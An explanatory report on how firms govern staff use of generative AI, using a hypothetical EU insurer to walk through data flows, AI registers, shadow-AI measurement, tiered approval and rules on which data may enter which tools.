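# How firms govern generative AI at work: data handling, model and data provenance, accountability and ethics

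## What a firm has to govern when its staff use generative AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content in response to a request. Office staff use it to draft letters, summarise reports, translate documents and write small programs. A firm that allows this has to decide what information staff may enter, find out which model it is using and what its developer trained it on, make a named person responsible for the results, and treat the people the results affect fairly. Firms had rules for confidential data and customer letters long before generative AI. But the software adds steps and companies between an employee's question and the letter a customer receives, and the old rules mostly don't cover those steps.

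The European Union's insurance and pensions authority, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries for its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though most had not got past a proof of concept. About 64% of the uses were internal and 36% were customer-facing, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Nearly half of the insurers had a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. Together, these figures imply that at least one insurer in seven was using generative AI without a dedicated AI policy.

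A hypothetical insurer with 2,000 staff operates in the European Union. Its claims department wants an AI assistant to draft letters to customers and plans to buy it from a vendor, a company that sells access to a model or to a product built on one.

### The path of one request

A claims handler has to tell a customer, Mr Hale, that the insurer will pay for his ruined kitchen floor but not for the boiler that leaked on it. She asks an AI assistant to write the letter.

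| Step | What happens | What to mark |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The handler types two sentences and attaches the surveyor's report | Decision: she chooses what to put in |
| Prompt | The assistant adds standing instructions on tone and complaint rights, then passages from Mr Hale's policy and claim notes | Decision, taken earlier: someone set which documents it may search |
| Model | The vendor's machines run the model on the whole prompt | Information leaves the firm |
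| Web search, if the firm allows it | The assistant sends a few search words to a search engine | Information leaves again, perhaps on other terms |
| Log | The assistant stores the prompt and the draft | Record |
| Use | The handler corrects the draft, sends it and files a copy | Decision, and a record on which the customer relies |

The handler sees very little of the prompt, which is everything sent to the model in one request. Most of it comes from retrieval, in which the software fetches passages from the firm's own documents and adds them to what she typed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) describes a similar request at an Indian insurer, where a claims officer asks whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). To find the right passages, the software turns the question into a long list of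 numbers, called an embedding, and looks for documents with similar numbers. Researchers have recovered most of the original text from embeddings, so a claim number in the question may be recoverable too, even though the list looks anonymous.

Where the prompt goes next depends on the product. Microsoft's *Privacy and protections* describes what happens in Copilot Chat, a workplace chatbot. Microsoft processes prompts and answers within its Microsoft 365 service boundary as a data processor (a company that handles data on its customer's instructions), and does not train the underlying models on them. Web searches are handled differently. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user mentions that the firm is considering buying a company called Fabrikam and asks for a summary of its finances. Copilot Chat sends the Bing search engine two short queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials".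 These leave out the purchase and any user or company identifiers, but they do include the target's name. Microsoft handles the queries as an independent controller, which means it decides for itself how to use the data within the law, and its commitment to keep European traffic in Europe does not cover them. A firm that checks only the terms for prompts would miss these differences.

Copilot Chat stores the prompt and the answer before the user sees the answer. So a draft that the user discards still exists, and the firm's IT administrator can read it, as Microsoft tells users. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the fuller product, also searches the firm's files and mail, but only those the user can already open.

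The most important moment for Mr Hale is when the handler accepts the draft. In the Indian example, the officer reads the assistant's answer and writes "not covered" on the file. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that the generated text has then become a record on which a person's claim depends. Copies also stay in the conversation history and sometimes in a cache of past answers. The software reuses cached answers when another officer asks something similar, so a mistake in one letter can turn up in the next.

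### What differs from older software

Schneider, Abraham and Meske (2024), in *Governance of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Companies*, argue that the scope of governance for generative AI is "endogenous to use", meaning that what a firm has to govern depends partly on what its staff do with the tool after it arrives. A firm can write down what a payroll system should do, test it against that and sign it off. They argue that generative AI doesn't allow this, because its users change what it is. An employee who tells a chatbot to translate everything she enters into German has made a translation service without a programmer. The risk changes along with the purpose. Polishing a marketing text may be harmless, but drafting a patent application with the same chatbot could leak an invention.

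This may not be very new, because staff have used spreadsheets to build unapproved software for decades, and some of those spreadsheets ended up running large parts of a business. But a chatbot takes almost no skill to use, and unlike a spreadsheet, it can give different answers to the same input. Staff can also reach one without asking anybody, which is called shadow AI when the firm hasn't approved the tool or account. The degree of freedom is partly a design choice. If the insurer's assistant offers a form with a claim number and six kinds of letter, it behaves much more like the payroll system than an open chat box does.

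Small changes in the wording of a prompt can also produce large changes in the answer, and models sometimes make false statements in fluent, confident prose. Schneider and colleagues conclude that firms have to check individual outputs, because a model with a good average score can still get a particular one wrong. If the insurer's assistant writes fifty good test letters, the insurer can have some confidence in it, but the handler still has to check the next letter.

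The model changes while the firm is using it. Developers release new versions quickly and may retire a model in less than a year, after which the firm may need to retest prompts that worked. Darapaneni and colleagues list other parts of the system, such as the search index, the ranking software, the filters and the cache. Each has its own supplier and version, and a change in any of them can change the letters. The claims department might notice that its drafts have become curter even though the insurer hasn't altered anything.

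### The developer's duties and the deployer's

Three kinds of company can be involved in producing one letter. A developer trains the model, a vendor sells access to it or to a product that uses it, and a deployer, here the insurer, uses the system in its own work. The vendor may be the developer or may resell another company's model.

A firm's control over a generative AI model depends on how it gets the model. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that a firm sending prompts to a developer's service controls the prompt, the documents that go with it and the filters around the call, but relies on its contract for the trained parameters, the training data, the updates and what the service logs. With an open-weight model, the firm can download the trained parameters and run them on its own machines. It then controls everything after the download, including whether the safety training stays in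 place, and takes over the patching and record-keeping that a vendor would otherwise do. Running the model in-house keeps prompts inside the firm but takes a good deal of work, and a claims department is unlikely to have the people for it.

The EU's AI Act also sets separate duties for providers, roughly the developers of AI systems, and for deployers. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Amendments in July 2026 moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The duty to make staff competent in AI remains. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*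 (2026) calls it an obligation of means, meaning that a firm must make a proper effort but need not guarantee the result.

According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it puts its own brand on a bought system, substantially modifies it or turns it to a high-risk use. Staff can change a tool's purpose by typing a different request, so an insurer could, in principle, take on these obligations without any manager deciding to. This is a good reason to write down what each tool is for.

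### A framework for the whole

Schneider and colleagues built their five-part framework from a literature review. They assessed the first 2,000 of about 15,600 Google Scholar results for their keywords, started from 58 articles, and compared their draft with earlier frameworks, including the AI risk framework of the US standards agency NIST.

Antecedents are the conditions a firm starts from, such as its culture, its staff's skills, its industry and the law. Scope is what the firm governs: data, models, systems, people and the organisation, including its suppliers. Each of these has targets, which are properties the firm can try to measure. One target for the insurer's data is that the policy wordings are current. A target for the assistant, as a system, is that someone can trace a letter to the person who sent it. A target for the handlers is that they can spot a false statement in a draft.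 People are the main addition to the earlier framework, because if handlers shape the tool through their use of it, a list of approved models leaves out much of what the firm has to govern.

A firm reaches the targets through governance mechanisms. Structural mechanisms are the roles and committees that determine who makes decisions. Procedural mechanisms guide how those decisions are made, through policies, monitoring and standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI. Relational mechanisms include training and knowledge sharing among colleagues, and technical mechanisms are controls in the software. The last part, consequences, covers what the firm gains in performance, risk reduction, staff attitudes and coordination.

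This last part is the weakest. The paper conjectures that staff will think better of a firm that trains them and sets clear values, and that governance helps adoption by reducing uncertainty, but it tests neither idea. It recognises that governance mechanisms have drawbacks. Human review may lower legal risk but slow each task, and if checking a letter takes as long as writing it, using AI saves no time. The framework is most useful as a checklist for finding what a firm has overlooked. It does not explain how to put any of this into practice, as the paper acknowledges.

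### From principle to evidence

"Protect customer data" is a principle. Everyone at the insurer agrees with it, but it is too general to settle whether a handler may paste a medical report into a free chatbot. A policy sets a specific rule. For example, the insurer's policy could allow staff to enter customers' health or bank details only into tools that the firm has approved for restricted data. "Restricted" is the top class in the firm's data classification, which sorts information by how much harm its disclosure would do. A control enforces the policy or checks that it is followed. In this case, the control is software on staff laptops that inspects a file before the browser sends it to an AI site. Evidence shows that the control ran.

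Suppose a claims handler at an insurer tries to upload a customer's medical report to a public chatbot. The software finds a policy number and a diagnosis, blocks the upload and shows her a link to the approved assistant. It also logs the time (17:42), the user (0417), her department (claims), the attempted upload (one PDF to a public chatbot), the rule applied (rule 4 on restricted data) and the outcome (blocked, notice shown). The log entry leaves out the report's contents because including them would create another copy of the data the insurer is trying to protect.

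The insurer's case is invented, but Samsung engineers did something similar in April 2023, when they pasted confidential semiconductor source code into a public chatbot to have it checked. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the people responsible for protecting the code had disclosed it themselves, without any break-in or stolen password. Samsung banned the tool, whereas the insurer's narrower control leaves the handler some way to get her letter written.

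*AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for governing AI across a company, turns both halves of this into general requirements: machines must be able to enforce policy while the AI is running, and every output or action must leave a record that someone can reconstruct later. This is a sound aim for uploads but fits less well where the policy calls for judgement. Software can recognise a bank account number, but a person has to judge whether the refusal to pay for Mr Hale's boiler is fair, so the control there is a review that records the reviewer's name and the date.

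The log entry shows that the control worked once, but it cannot show how many reports staff photographed with their own phones. Thirty such entries from one team in a month would suggest that the team has no approved tool for something it does every day, and the insurer should probably look into that before it sends another reminder.

Firms differ widely in how much of their AI governance they have written down. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports on a bank that requires a human in the loop for every AI system, while a participant from an enterprise services company described "Wild West externally, internal policies emerging". The study found that regulated industries get much of their governance from outside, while others have to develop their own.

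### What 160 published guidelines contain

The largest collection of such documents comes from *Generative AI and LLMs in Industry* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025). (LLMs are large language models, which produce text.) It covers 160 companies in fourteen industries, with thirty in technology and ten in each of the others. The researchers looked first for an official guideline. If a company had none, they used a page from its website that described its policy or, failing that, an interview with its head in a prominent news outlet. They replaced companies that had none of these. *IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), the paper on the dataset, reports a total of 104,565 words, or about 650 per document.

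Jiao and colleagues then counted words in the documents. "Ethical" appears 216 times and "integrity" 211 times, and "privacy" appears 227 times in the legal sector's documents alone. "Disclosure" appears only 14 times in the whole collection, "misinformation" 19 times and "skepticism" five. They conclude that guidelines should pay more attention to disclosure. That seems right even if one doubts the value of counting words, since someone like Mr Hale might want to know that software drafted his letter.

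However, the counts are a poor guide to how firms govern their staff, as the list of documents shows. It includes a news report that JPMorgan Chase restricted its staff's use of ChatGPT, an article about a digital assistant for employees of the Chilean company Falabella, and a product page for a system that stops people following others through secure doors. An article about Domino's, the pizza company, whose stock ticker is DPZ, is listed under the Brazilian advertising agency DPZ&T. One of the legal documents is about data protection and privacy legislation, which may account for some of those 227 mentions. Many of the other documents, such as Google's AI principles, are a developer's commitments about the AI it builds and sells. Staff at a company that deploys AI could not work from them.

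The sample also cannot show how common policies are, because the researchers replaced every company that had none. Measuring that requires a survey such as the Conference Board's, which Jiao and colleagues cite. It found that 26% of organisations had a policy on generative AI and another 23% were writing one.

Even the genuine guidelines contain only what companies chose to publish. They set out principles and some policies but would hardly ever include records such as blocked uploads or log entries, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone enforces them. The researchers found marketing language throughout and a "troubling disconnect" between claims of responsible AI and actual practice. A firm looking for a text to adapt would do better with the few documents whose titles address people at work, including Fujitsu's guidelines for using generative AI and Rocket Lawyer's workplace policy.

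## Finding the tools in use and deciding which uses need approval

A workplace policy only helps with tools that the firm knows about. The insurer knows about the letter assistant because the claims department asked for it. But nobody asked for the free chatbot that some handlers may use on their own accounts, the image generator that marketing pays for by credit card, or the meeting software that gained the ability to write minutes in an update and now does so. To govern these tools, the insurer needs a register that lists the firm's uses of AI and gives each one an owner and a level of review.

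Financial regulators have started to expect firms to keep registers of the AI they use. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions in October 2026, and the first requirements take effect a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The consultation draft called for a complete, up-to-date inventory that includes third-party AI, as Waystone (2026) summarised it. In the United States, twelve states joined a 2026 pilot of a questionnaire in which insurers first count the AI they use, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*.

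### Where to look

Network records are the easiest place to start. If the IT department logs the web addresses that office computers connect to, it can search the log for well-known AI services and count each department's visits. This works for chatbots in a browser but much less well for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act through other software. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, note that an agent's traffic is encrypted and often passes through a shared delivery network or a reseller with an unfamiliar name. The log doesn't show which program opened the connection. It also misses laptops outside the office network, and a model running on the laptop itself produces no outside traffic. A list of installed software doesn't fill the gap, because a working agent can be a script of a few dozen lines with no installer.

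Canale and Soulis built a detector that runs hourly on Windows laptops and combines several weak clues, such as a connection to a known AI service and the commands that the same program runs. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads. Some of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which behave exactly like an agent but connect to a non-AI service. Two simple rules based only on behaviour flagged every twin, while the detector flagged none. The detector found every agent in most runs, but only about one scan in three caught an agent that ran intermittently. The test is small, and claims handlers are less likely than programmers to write their own agents, so the insurer could reasonably start with the network log.

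The same paper models how unapproved tools might multiply once agents build them. X is the number of such tools. Each month the firm retires a share δ of them, and each of the A employees who use agents builds ρ new ones. A share φ of the existing tools are agents themselves, and each of those builds σ more. Next month's number is then (1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA. If σφ is larger than δ, the number grows exponentially, however few staff the firm has. In the paper's illustration, raising δ from 5% to 15% a month stops the exponential growth but still leaves the firm with ten tools per employee. For the insurer that would be 20,000 tools, which seems far-fetched, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of σ. Still, δ depends partly on the register, because a firm can't deliberately retire a tool it hasn't found.

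The finance department can search contracts, card statements and expense claims for the names of AI vendors. This finds tools the firm pays for, such as an image generator used by the marketing team, but not free accounts or subscriptions that staff pay for themselves. *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports a study by MIT's Project NANDA in which 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while employees at more than 90% used personal AI tools for work. A firm that checked only its purchases could miss most of its staff's AI use.

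Software that the firm already has may also gain AI features. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists AI features embedded in enterprise platforms among the factors that make AI use harder for an organisation to see and audit. Network logs and purchase records won't reliably show these features, because the firm may not have bought anything new and the traffic may go to a vendor it has used for years. Someone has to check the administrator settings of each major product, record which AI features are on, and repeat the check after large updates and at each renewal.

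The insurer will learn about much of the remaining use only if staff report it, and many would rather not. In a 2025 study of 48,000 people that Canale and Soulis cite, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI. To give staff a reason to report, the insurer could offer a month-long amnesty. Staff would list the tools and accounts they use, the tasks they use them for and the kinds of data involved, and the insurer would promise not to discipline anyone for past use that they report. It should say in advance what the promise doesn't cover. If a handler reports that she pasted a customer's medical report into a free chatbot, the insurer may have to notify the data protection authority, even though it won't discipline her. The answers about tasks are probably the most useful, since they show which tasks lack an approved tool.

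### What each entry needs

The Australian government's National AI Centre's *AI systems register template* (2025) has twelve fields. The insurer's entry for the letter assistant might look like this.

| Field | The insurer's entry |
|---|---|
| System name and version | Claims letter assistant, pilot 1, with the model's name and version |
| System owner | The head of claims, by name |
| System status | Pilot |
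| Source | The vendor, and the developer of the model if different |
| Purpose | Shorten the time between a decision and the letter |
| Intended uses | Draft letters after a handler has decided the claim |
| Known limitations and prohibited use | May misquote the policy; must not decide claims |
| Foreseeable misuse | A handler asks it whether to pay |
| Data sources and type | Policy wordings, claim notes and surveyors' reports (text and photographs) |
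| Registered date | The day the entry first went in |
| Screening result | Elevated (the other options are normal and unacceptable) |
| People affected | Customers, claims handlers, the complaints team |

The National AI Centre's *AI register template* (2026) keeps the same fields, but several descriptions are in the wrong rows. The description for "registered date", for example, reads "Risk level assessment result". A firm copying the template should use the wording from the 2025 edition.

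The insurer should also give each entry a permanent number. The US government has published a register of its agencies' AI uses every year since 2023, but the entries had no lasting identifiers. When Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) tried to follow individual uses from one edition to the next in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, they had to match entries by title and description and have a person check the doubtful pairs. Permanent numbers would have saved most of that work. Each entry should also record the class of data involved, the date of the next review, and the reason for any change in the level of review, and the insurer should keep old versions.

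The insurer also has to decide what counts as one entry. In the 2025 federal register, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot in a separate file on off-the-shelf AI, but that file had no questions about the data each use involved or who oversaw it. A single entry for Copilot would leave the insurer without the same details, because staff can use it both to tidy meeting notes and to draft a letter refusing a claim. An entry for every request would be impractical, but one for each kind of task is workable, with the harmless tasks grouped together.

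Das and colleagues cite a US Government Accountability Office review that found incomplete or inaccurate inventories at 15 of 20 agencies, even though the agencies had a legal duty to keep them. The insurer should expect gaps in its own inventory and make one person responsible for looking for them.

### What Verizon measured

The most useful recent figures on shadow AI come from Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, because they reflect activity on company devices rather than survey answers. 45% of employees regularly used AI, up from 15% a year earlier, with regular use defined as reaching an AI platform at least once every 15 days, whether or not the employer had authorised it. Among users, 67% had non-corporate accounts, down from 72%. The average company also had unauthorised AI extensions in the browsers of more than 15% of its users, and such extensions often collect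 information about the pages a person visits.

The summary in Verizon's accompanying press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes the increase as growth in "unapproved" use, although the report's 45% includes staff who use tools their employers bought for them. The 67% comes closer to measuring shadow AI, but it is a share of users, not employees, and it doesn't show what those users typed.

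Staff submitted source code to outside AI models far more often than any other type of data, followed by images and other structured data. These findings come from 858,440 events recorded by data loss prevention software, which inspects files and text as they leave a device. About 3.2% of policy violations involved research or technical documents. These are shares of the events the software flagged, so they depend on what each company set it to detect, and they exclude companies without such software. The software would also miss most work on personal phones. An insurer with few programmers would probably find that customer records ranked much higher.

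### Why other figures disagree

Published estimates of shadow AI range from under half to more than nine-tenths, largely because they are percentages of different groups. Project NANDA's 90% is a share of companies, based on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of public AI projects. A company can be among the 90% even if most of its staff never use a chatbot. Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 figure of 78%, which Canale and Soulis cite, is the share of AI users, not of all workers, who bring their own AI tools to work.

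The surveys also ask different questions. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October 2026 that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. In June 2026, *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. The two polls had different samples and wording, which may explain why the figure for banned tools is higher even though any banned tool is also unapproved. A third poll asked 6,500 people in seven countries about data, and 43% said they had shared sensitive work information with AI tools without their employer's knowledge (ASIS International, *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*).

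Who pays for a survey may also affect its results. TechRadar, which published the first two stories, tagged one with Ricoh's name and the other with PagerDuty's, and both companies sell workplace technology. A vendor can get a high number without falsifying anything by defining "unapproved" broadly.

The choice of organisations can have a similar effect. IBM's annual breach study found that 68% of organisations had no governance to manage AI or detect shadow AI, up from 63% in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. But all 602 organisations in the study had suffered a data breach (IBM, 2026), so they may well be worse governed than most. The insurer can't work out from any of these numbers how many of its own 2,000 staff use unapproved tools, so it still has to check.

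### Whether to ban the tools

A ban is the quickest response, and there is a reasonable case for it. The insurer can announce one in a day, while negotiating a vendor contract may take months. It also can't take back a medical report once someone has sent it to a company that has no obligations to the insurer. A ban is also a clear rule for staff. Samsung chose a ban after its source-code leak.

Bans may fail because people ignore them or work around them. Canale and Soulis argue that if a firm blocks tools without being able to see their use, it only pushes that use into less visible channels. They cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves a firm with nearly as much risk as doing nothing, though such a result depends on the numbers chosen for the model. The survey in which two-thirds admit to using banned tools also suggests that bans are often ignored, but it doesn't show how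 many people would have used the tools, or how much confidential data they would have entered, without a ban.

When an insurer blocks a chatbot, a handler with forty letters to write will probably use an approved assistant if she has one that does the job. Otherwise she may use her phone, which leaves no entry even in the insurer's network log. Banning particular tools or kinds of data therefore makes sense alongside an approved alternative, but a ban on everything is harder to defend, except for a few weeks while the firm arranges that alternative.

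### What happened at FinCo

Approving AI uses one by one can have much the same result as banning them. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), a briefing from an MIT research centre, describes a global financial services firm under the pseudonym FinCo. When generative AI tools appeared in late 2022, FinCo's staff began using unapproved ones to draft client messages, summarise reports and write marketing copy. Its executives were alarmed and moved quickly. The data, IT and ethics teams wrote a set of principles, one of which ruled out automated decision-making. The board then asked for a comprehensive policy, which took close to a year and involved hundreds of people.

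FinCo also set up regional committees that reviewed low-risk and medium-risk proposals every month, and a corporate committee that reviewed high-risk ones every quarter. For experiments, the firm built an internal chatbot called FinGPT, which blocked outbound internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information.

A year later, new projects had almost stopped. The policy was out of date by the time FinCo finished it. The committees took six months to approve a low-risk agent prototype that used no sensitive data. Risk, compliance, legal, procurement and architecture teams each had their own criteria, and nobody coordinated them. Employees needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to open FinGPT, even though its controls were already running. Vendors began pitching directly to business leaders whose requests had stalled in the committees. Frustrated teams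 went back to unapproved tools, and shadow AI spread more widely than before. The board then ordered a redesign.

FinCo never banned generative AI, but for a team that had waited six months the difference was slight.

### The arithmetic of the queue

A committee can get into this state without anyone on it being slow or unreasonable. Suppose the insurer's staff send in 25 proposals a month and its committee clears 10. The queue grows by 15 a month and reaches 90 after six months. If the committee takes proposals in order, a new one then waits nine months, even if it only asks to tidy the wording of a web page. If an extra meeting had let the committee clear 15 a month, 60 proposals would still be waiting.

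If 70% of proposals are simple enough for someone else to approve, only 7.5 a month reach the committee, which leaves it room for 2.5 from the backlog. At that rate it would need three years to clear all 90. But if the insurer re-sorts the backlog by the same rule, 63 of the 90 leave the committee's queue at once, and it clears the other 27 in about eleven months. With 60% delegated, the backlog would stay the same size, because 10 proposals would reach the committee each month and it would decide 10. Quicker approval may also encourage more proposals, but with 70% delegated the committee can keep up with as many as 33 a month.

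### Three tiers and a short form

Van der Meulen and colleagues propose "minimum viable governance", the least governance that still manages the risk and lets the firm experiment. In their main example, another highly regulated organisation sorted its AI projects into three risk tiers. A committee reviewed high-risk projects in full, middle-tier projects could go ahead on self-service platforms with preset controls, and low-risk projects went ahead on their own with approved tools. The organisation assigned projects to tiers using short intake forms that reviewers could read without a meeting. It later rechecked projects to see whether their risk had changed, and one of its leaders said it would revisit an initiative that took off.

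At the insurer, the tiers could work like this.

| Tier | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Polishing a public web page in an approved tool | Standing approval, given once for the whole category |
| Middle | Summarising claim notes for a handler on the insurer's own platform | The department head, from the form |
| High | Drafting letters that refuse claims; ranking claims by suspected fraud | The committee |

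In a statement reproduced by ANU Cybernetics, Australia's finance department gives standing approval for low-risk uses, such as drafting emails with Microsoft 365 Copilot, provided that the information is classified no higher than "OFFICIAL".

For the intake form, the insurer could start from the National AI Centre's *AI screening questions* (2026), a list of seven yes/no questions:

1. Does the system handle personal or confidential information?
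2. Does it deal with end users without meaningful human oversight?
3. Does it act on its own at scale, or in ways that would be hard to stop?
4. Does it affect decisions about vulnerable or marginalised people?
5. Does it operate in a regulated area or have legal effects on individuals?
6. Would harm from a wrong decision be hard to contest or reverse?
7. Does it serve many purposes, or adapt easily to new ones?

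A single yes means that the use may need closer oversight. The seventh question's examples include any system based on a general-purpose language model, so almost every use of generative AI gets a yes, including the web page. The form as published would therefore send nearly every use for closer review and recreate FinCo's queue. The Centre invites organisations to adapt the questions. The insurer could answer the seventh question once for each tool, when it approves the tool, and use the other six to sort the uses. It should also narrow the fifth question to legal effects on a person, because nearly everything an insurer does is in a regulated area.

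With these changes, the web page gets six noes and the claim summaries get a yes to the first question only. The letter assistant goes to the committee, with a yes to the first and fifth questions and arguably the fourth, since some claimants are ill or elderly.

The evidence for this approach is thin. FinCo is a pseudonym for one firm, and the researchers interviewed seventeen of its leaders, who may not know exactly what their frustrated staff were doing. The briefing has no figures for shadow AI before or after the committees, and it doesn't report how the redesign turned out. It cites earlier research by the same centre, in which organisations with well-developed "minimum viable policy" practices halved the time they took to make complex decisions. But that comparison can't show that the practices caused the improvement, because well-run organisations may be better at both policy and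 quick decisions. The centre's funders also include companies, such as banks and insurers, that want to use AI faster. The queue arithmetic doesn't depend on who funds the research, but a firm has to count its own proposals to know whether it has a queue.

### When heavier review is worth the delay

A committee has good reasons to spend a whole meeting on the letter assistant. A bad letter harms the customer, who had no say in whether the insurer used AI, whereas delay harms the insurer. A customer who is wrongly told that the policy doesn't cover his boiler may believe it and never complain. In regulated work, the firm may also have to show a regulator years later why it thought a use was safe, and a record of a proper review is better evidence than a ticked box.

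They don't justify sending every request to the committee. The organisation with three tiers was also highly regulated, and it reserved full review for the top tier. A committee that has to read requests about web pages has less time for the fraud-ranking tool.

Under Singapore's consultation draft, as Waystone summarises it, firms should assess each use by its impact on customers, operations and compliance, its complexity, and how heavily the firm relies on it. This is a more precise test than whether a business is regulated. The letter assistant might score low on reliance during a pilot with five handlers and high a year later, when the department no longer has enough people to write the letters by hand.

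Review can also happen earlier and take less time. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe another financial firm that put a risk officer on the team building its data platform from the first day. The team later passed a full audit with no findings. A 2,000-person insurer could probably afford this for only one or two projects, but the letter assistant might be one of them.

### When a risky use gets a low tier

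Delegation makes the opposite failure more likely, where a low-risk use becomes riskier without further review. Suppose the complaints team asks to use an approved chatbot to summarise the month's complaints with the names removed. Every answer on the form is no, so the use is low-risk and starts the same day. Later, the team falls behind, and its manager asks the chatbot to mark the complaints that look weak so that staff can answer them last. The tool and the data are the same, but the chatbot now affects who waits, and nobody outside the team knows.

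A few such cases are likely even if people fill in the form honestly. If the insurer delegates 17.5 proposals a month and 4% of them are in the wrong tier, about eight risky uses a year will start without proper review. People also aren't always careful with a form when their answer determines whether they wait a day or months.

The US federal registers let outsiders see how agencies classify their AI uses. Das and colleagues followed 272 uses that agencies had placed in the top class in 2024 because they affected people's rights or safety. By 2025, the government had merged the rights and safety labels into a single "high-impact" class, and 44 of the uses were no longer in the top class. Agencies had to justify the change for 16 of these. They classified the other 28 directly as "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Once a use left the top class,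 the agency also no longer had to answer the questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals.

Written reasons were often little better. All 32 of the Justice Department's justifications in 2025 used the same sentence, which only restated the definition. The department also had two entries for PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. One of its offices classed the tool as high-impact, but the Bureau of Prisons didn't. Some of the 44 changes may well have been correct, but readers often can't tell from the public entries.

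Das and colleagues also question the usual reason for a low rating, that a person still makes the final decision. They point out that when software sorts cases for quick approval or closer scrutiny, it has shaped the outcome before anyone reads the file. The complaints team's chatbot shapes outcomes in the same way.

The insurer can guard against this without going back to reviewing everything. It can require a specific written reason whenever a use moves down a tier, and have someone outside the department read a couple of the low-tier forms each month. It can also set a review date for every use and bring it forward if the data changes, many more people start using the tool, or its output begins to affect how the insurer treats a customer. The complaints manager might not think to report what she changed in the autumn, but a reviewer who asked her in January how the team now uses the chatbot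 would probably find out.

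## Rules for what staff may enter and share

Even with a complete register, a handler using the approved letter assistant must decide, perhaps twenty times a day, whether to paste a document into it. She can't ask the legal department each time, so she needs a rule she can apply in a few seconds. A table works well, with the firm's data classes down the side and the kinds of tool across the top.

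### The insurer's table

| Data class | Personal account | Approved business account | Model run in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public: published policy wordings, the website | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internal: procedures, training material, staff notices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confidential: customers' names and addresses, claim notes, surveyors' reports, unpublished results | No | For a task on the register, one claim at a time | For a task on the register; whole files of claims need the department head's approval |
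| Restricted: medical reports, bank details, fraud investigations | No | Only if the register lists the tool for restricted data, and only the passages the task needs | For a task on the register, and only by staff who can already open the file |

An employee opens a personal account on terms the insurer has never seen. The insurer can't read or delete the conversations in it, and she keeps them when she leaves. Staff may therefore enter only public information there, since anyone can already read it. The insurer holds the business accounts, so the rules in the middle column depend on its contracts, especially on how long each vendor keeps prompts. With an in-house model, colleagues may be able to open the logs, and most of them have no reason to see a customer's medical report. Staff may not enter passwords or access keys in any of the three, because no drafting task needs them.

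The handler may attach the surveyor's report for Mr Hale's letter because the report is classed as confidential, not restricted, and the letter assistant is on the register for that task. Suppose another customer slipped on a wet floor and is claiming for a broken wrist. Her medical report is restricted, and the insurer hasn't approved the pilot assistant for restricted data. The handler can let the assistant draft the part about the floor and write the paragraph about the wrist herself. This is slower, and if it happens often, the insurer should consider approving a tool for restricted data.

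A document containing data from several classes takes the highest class. Hawkeye Community College's *Generative AI Policy & Guidelines* adds that any summary or copy keeps the class of its source, so staff can't summarise a medical report in one tool and paste the summary into another. Read literally, the rule would also make the annual number of injury claims restricted, because that number summarises restricted files. To avoid this, the insurer could let the head of claims lower the class of particular outputs. Classes can also change over time. For example, the insurer's annual results are confidential until it publishes them.

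### How published rules compare

The State of Iowa's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025) is stricter and simpler. Employees and contractors may not submit sensitive or protected data to any AI system, including an automatic meeting note-taker, without prior written authorisation from the state's Department of Management. They may not use personal accounts for work at all, and free tools need written approval. The policy describes "sensitive" data as internal communications, so an employee would apparently need written authorisation before asking an approved assistant to tidy an internal email. Under this policy, most cells in the insurer's table would read "No, unless authorised". Staff could easily remember the rule, but they could do very little with the tools. Oregon's chief information officer took a similar line in an interim memo, *Updated Interim Generative AI Access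 and Usage Guidance* (Woods, 2025), which limited Microsoft Copilot and similar tools to the state's "Published" and "Limited" data levels.

According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, the classification of the data determines which AI tool staff at Australia's Department of Finance may use, whatever the task. Staff may enter only unofficial information and non-sensitive official information into Copilot Chat and public tools such as ChatGPT. The full Copilot licence has two modes. Staff must keep personal and protected information out of "web mode", but may use sensitive and protected information in "work mode" for a registered use. The department tells staff to consult their supervisor before using AI with personal, protected or classified information, and to register the use if nobody has approved it already.

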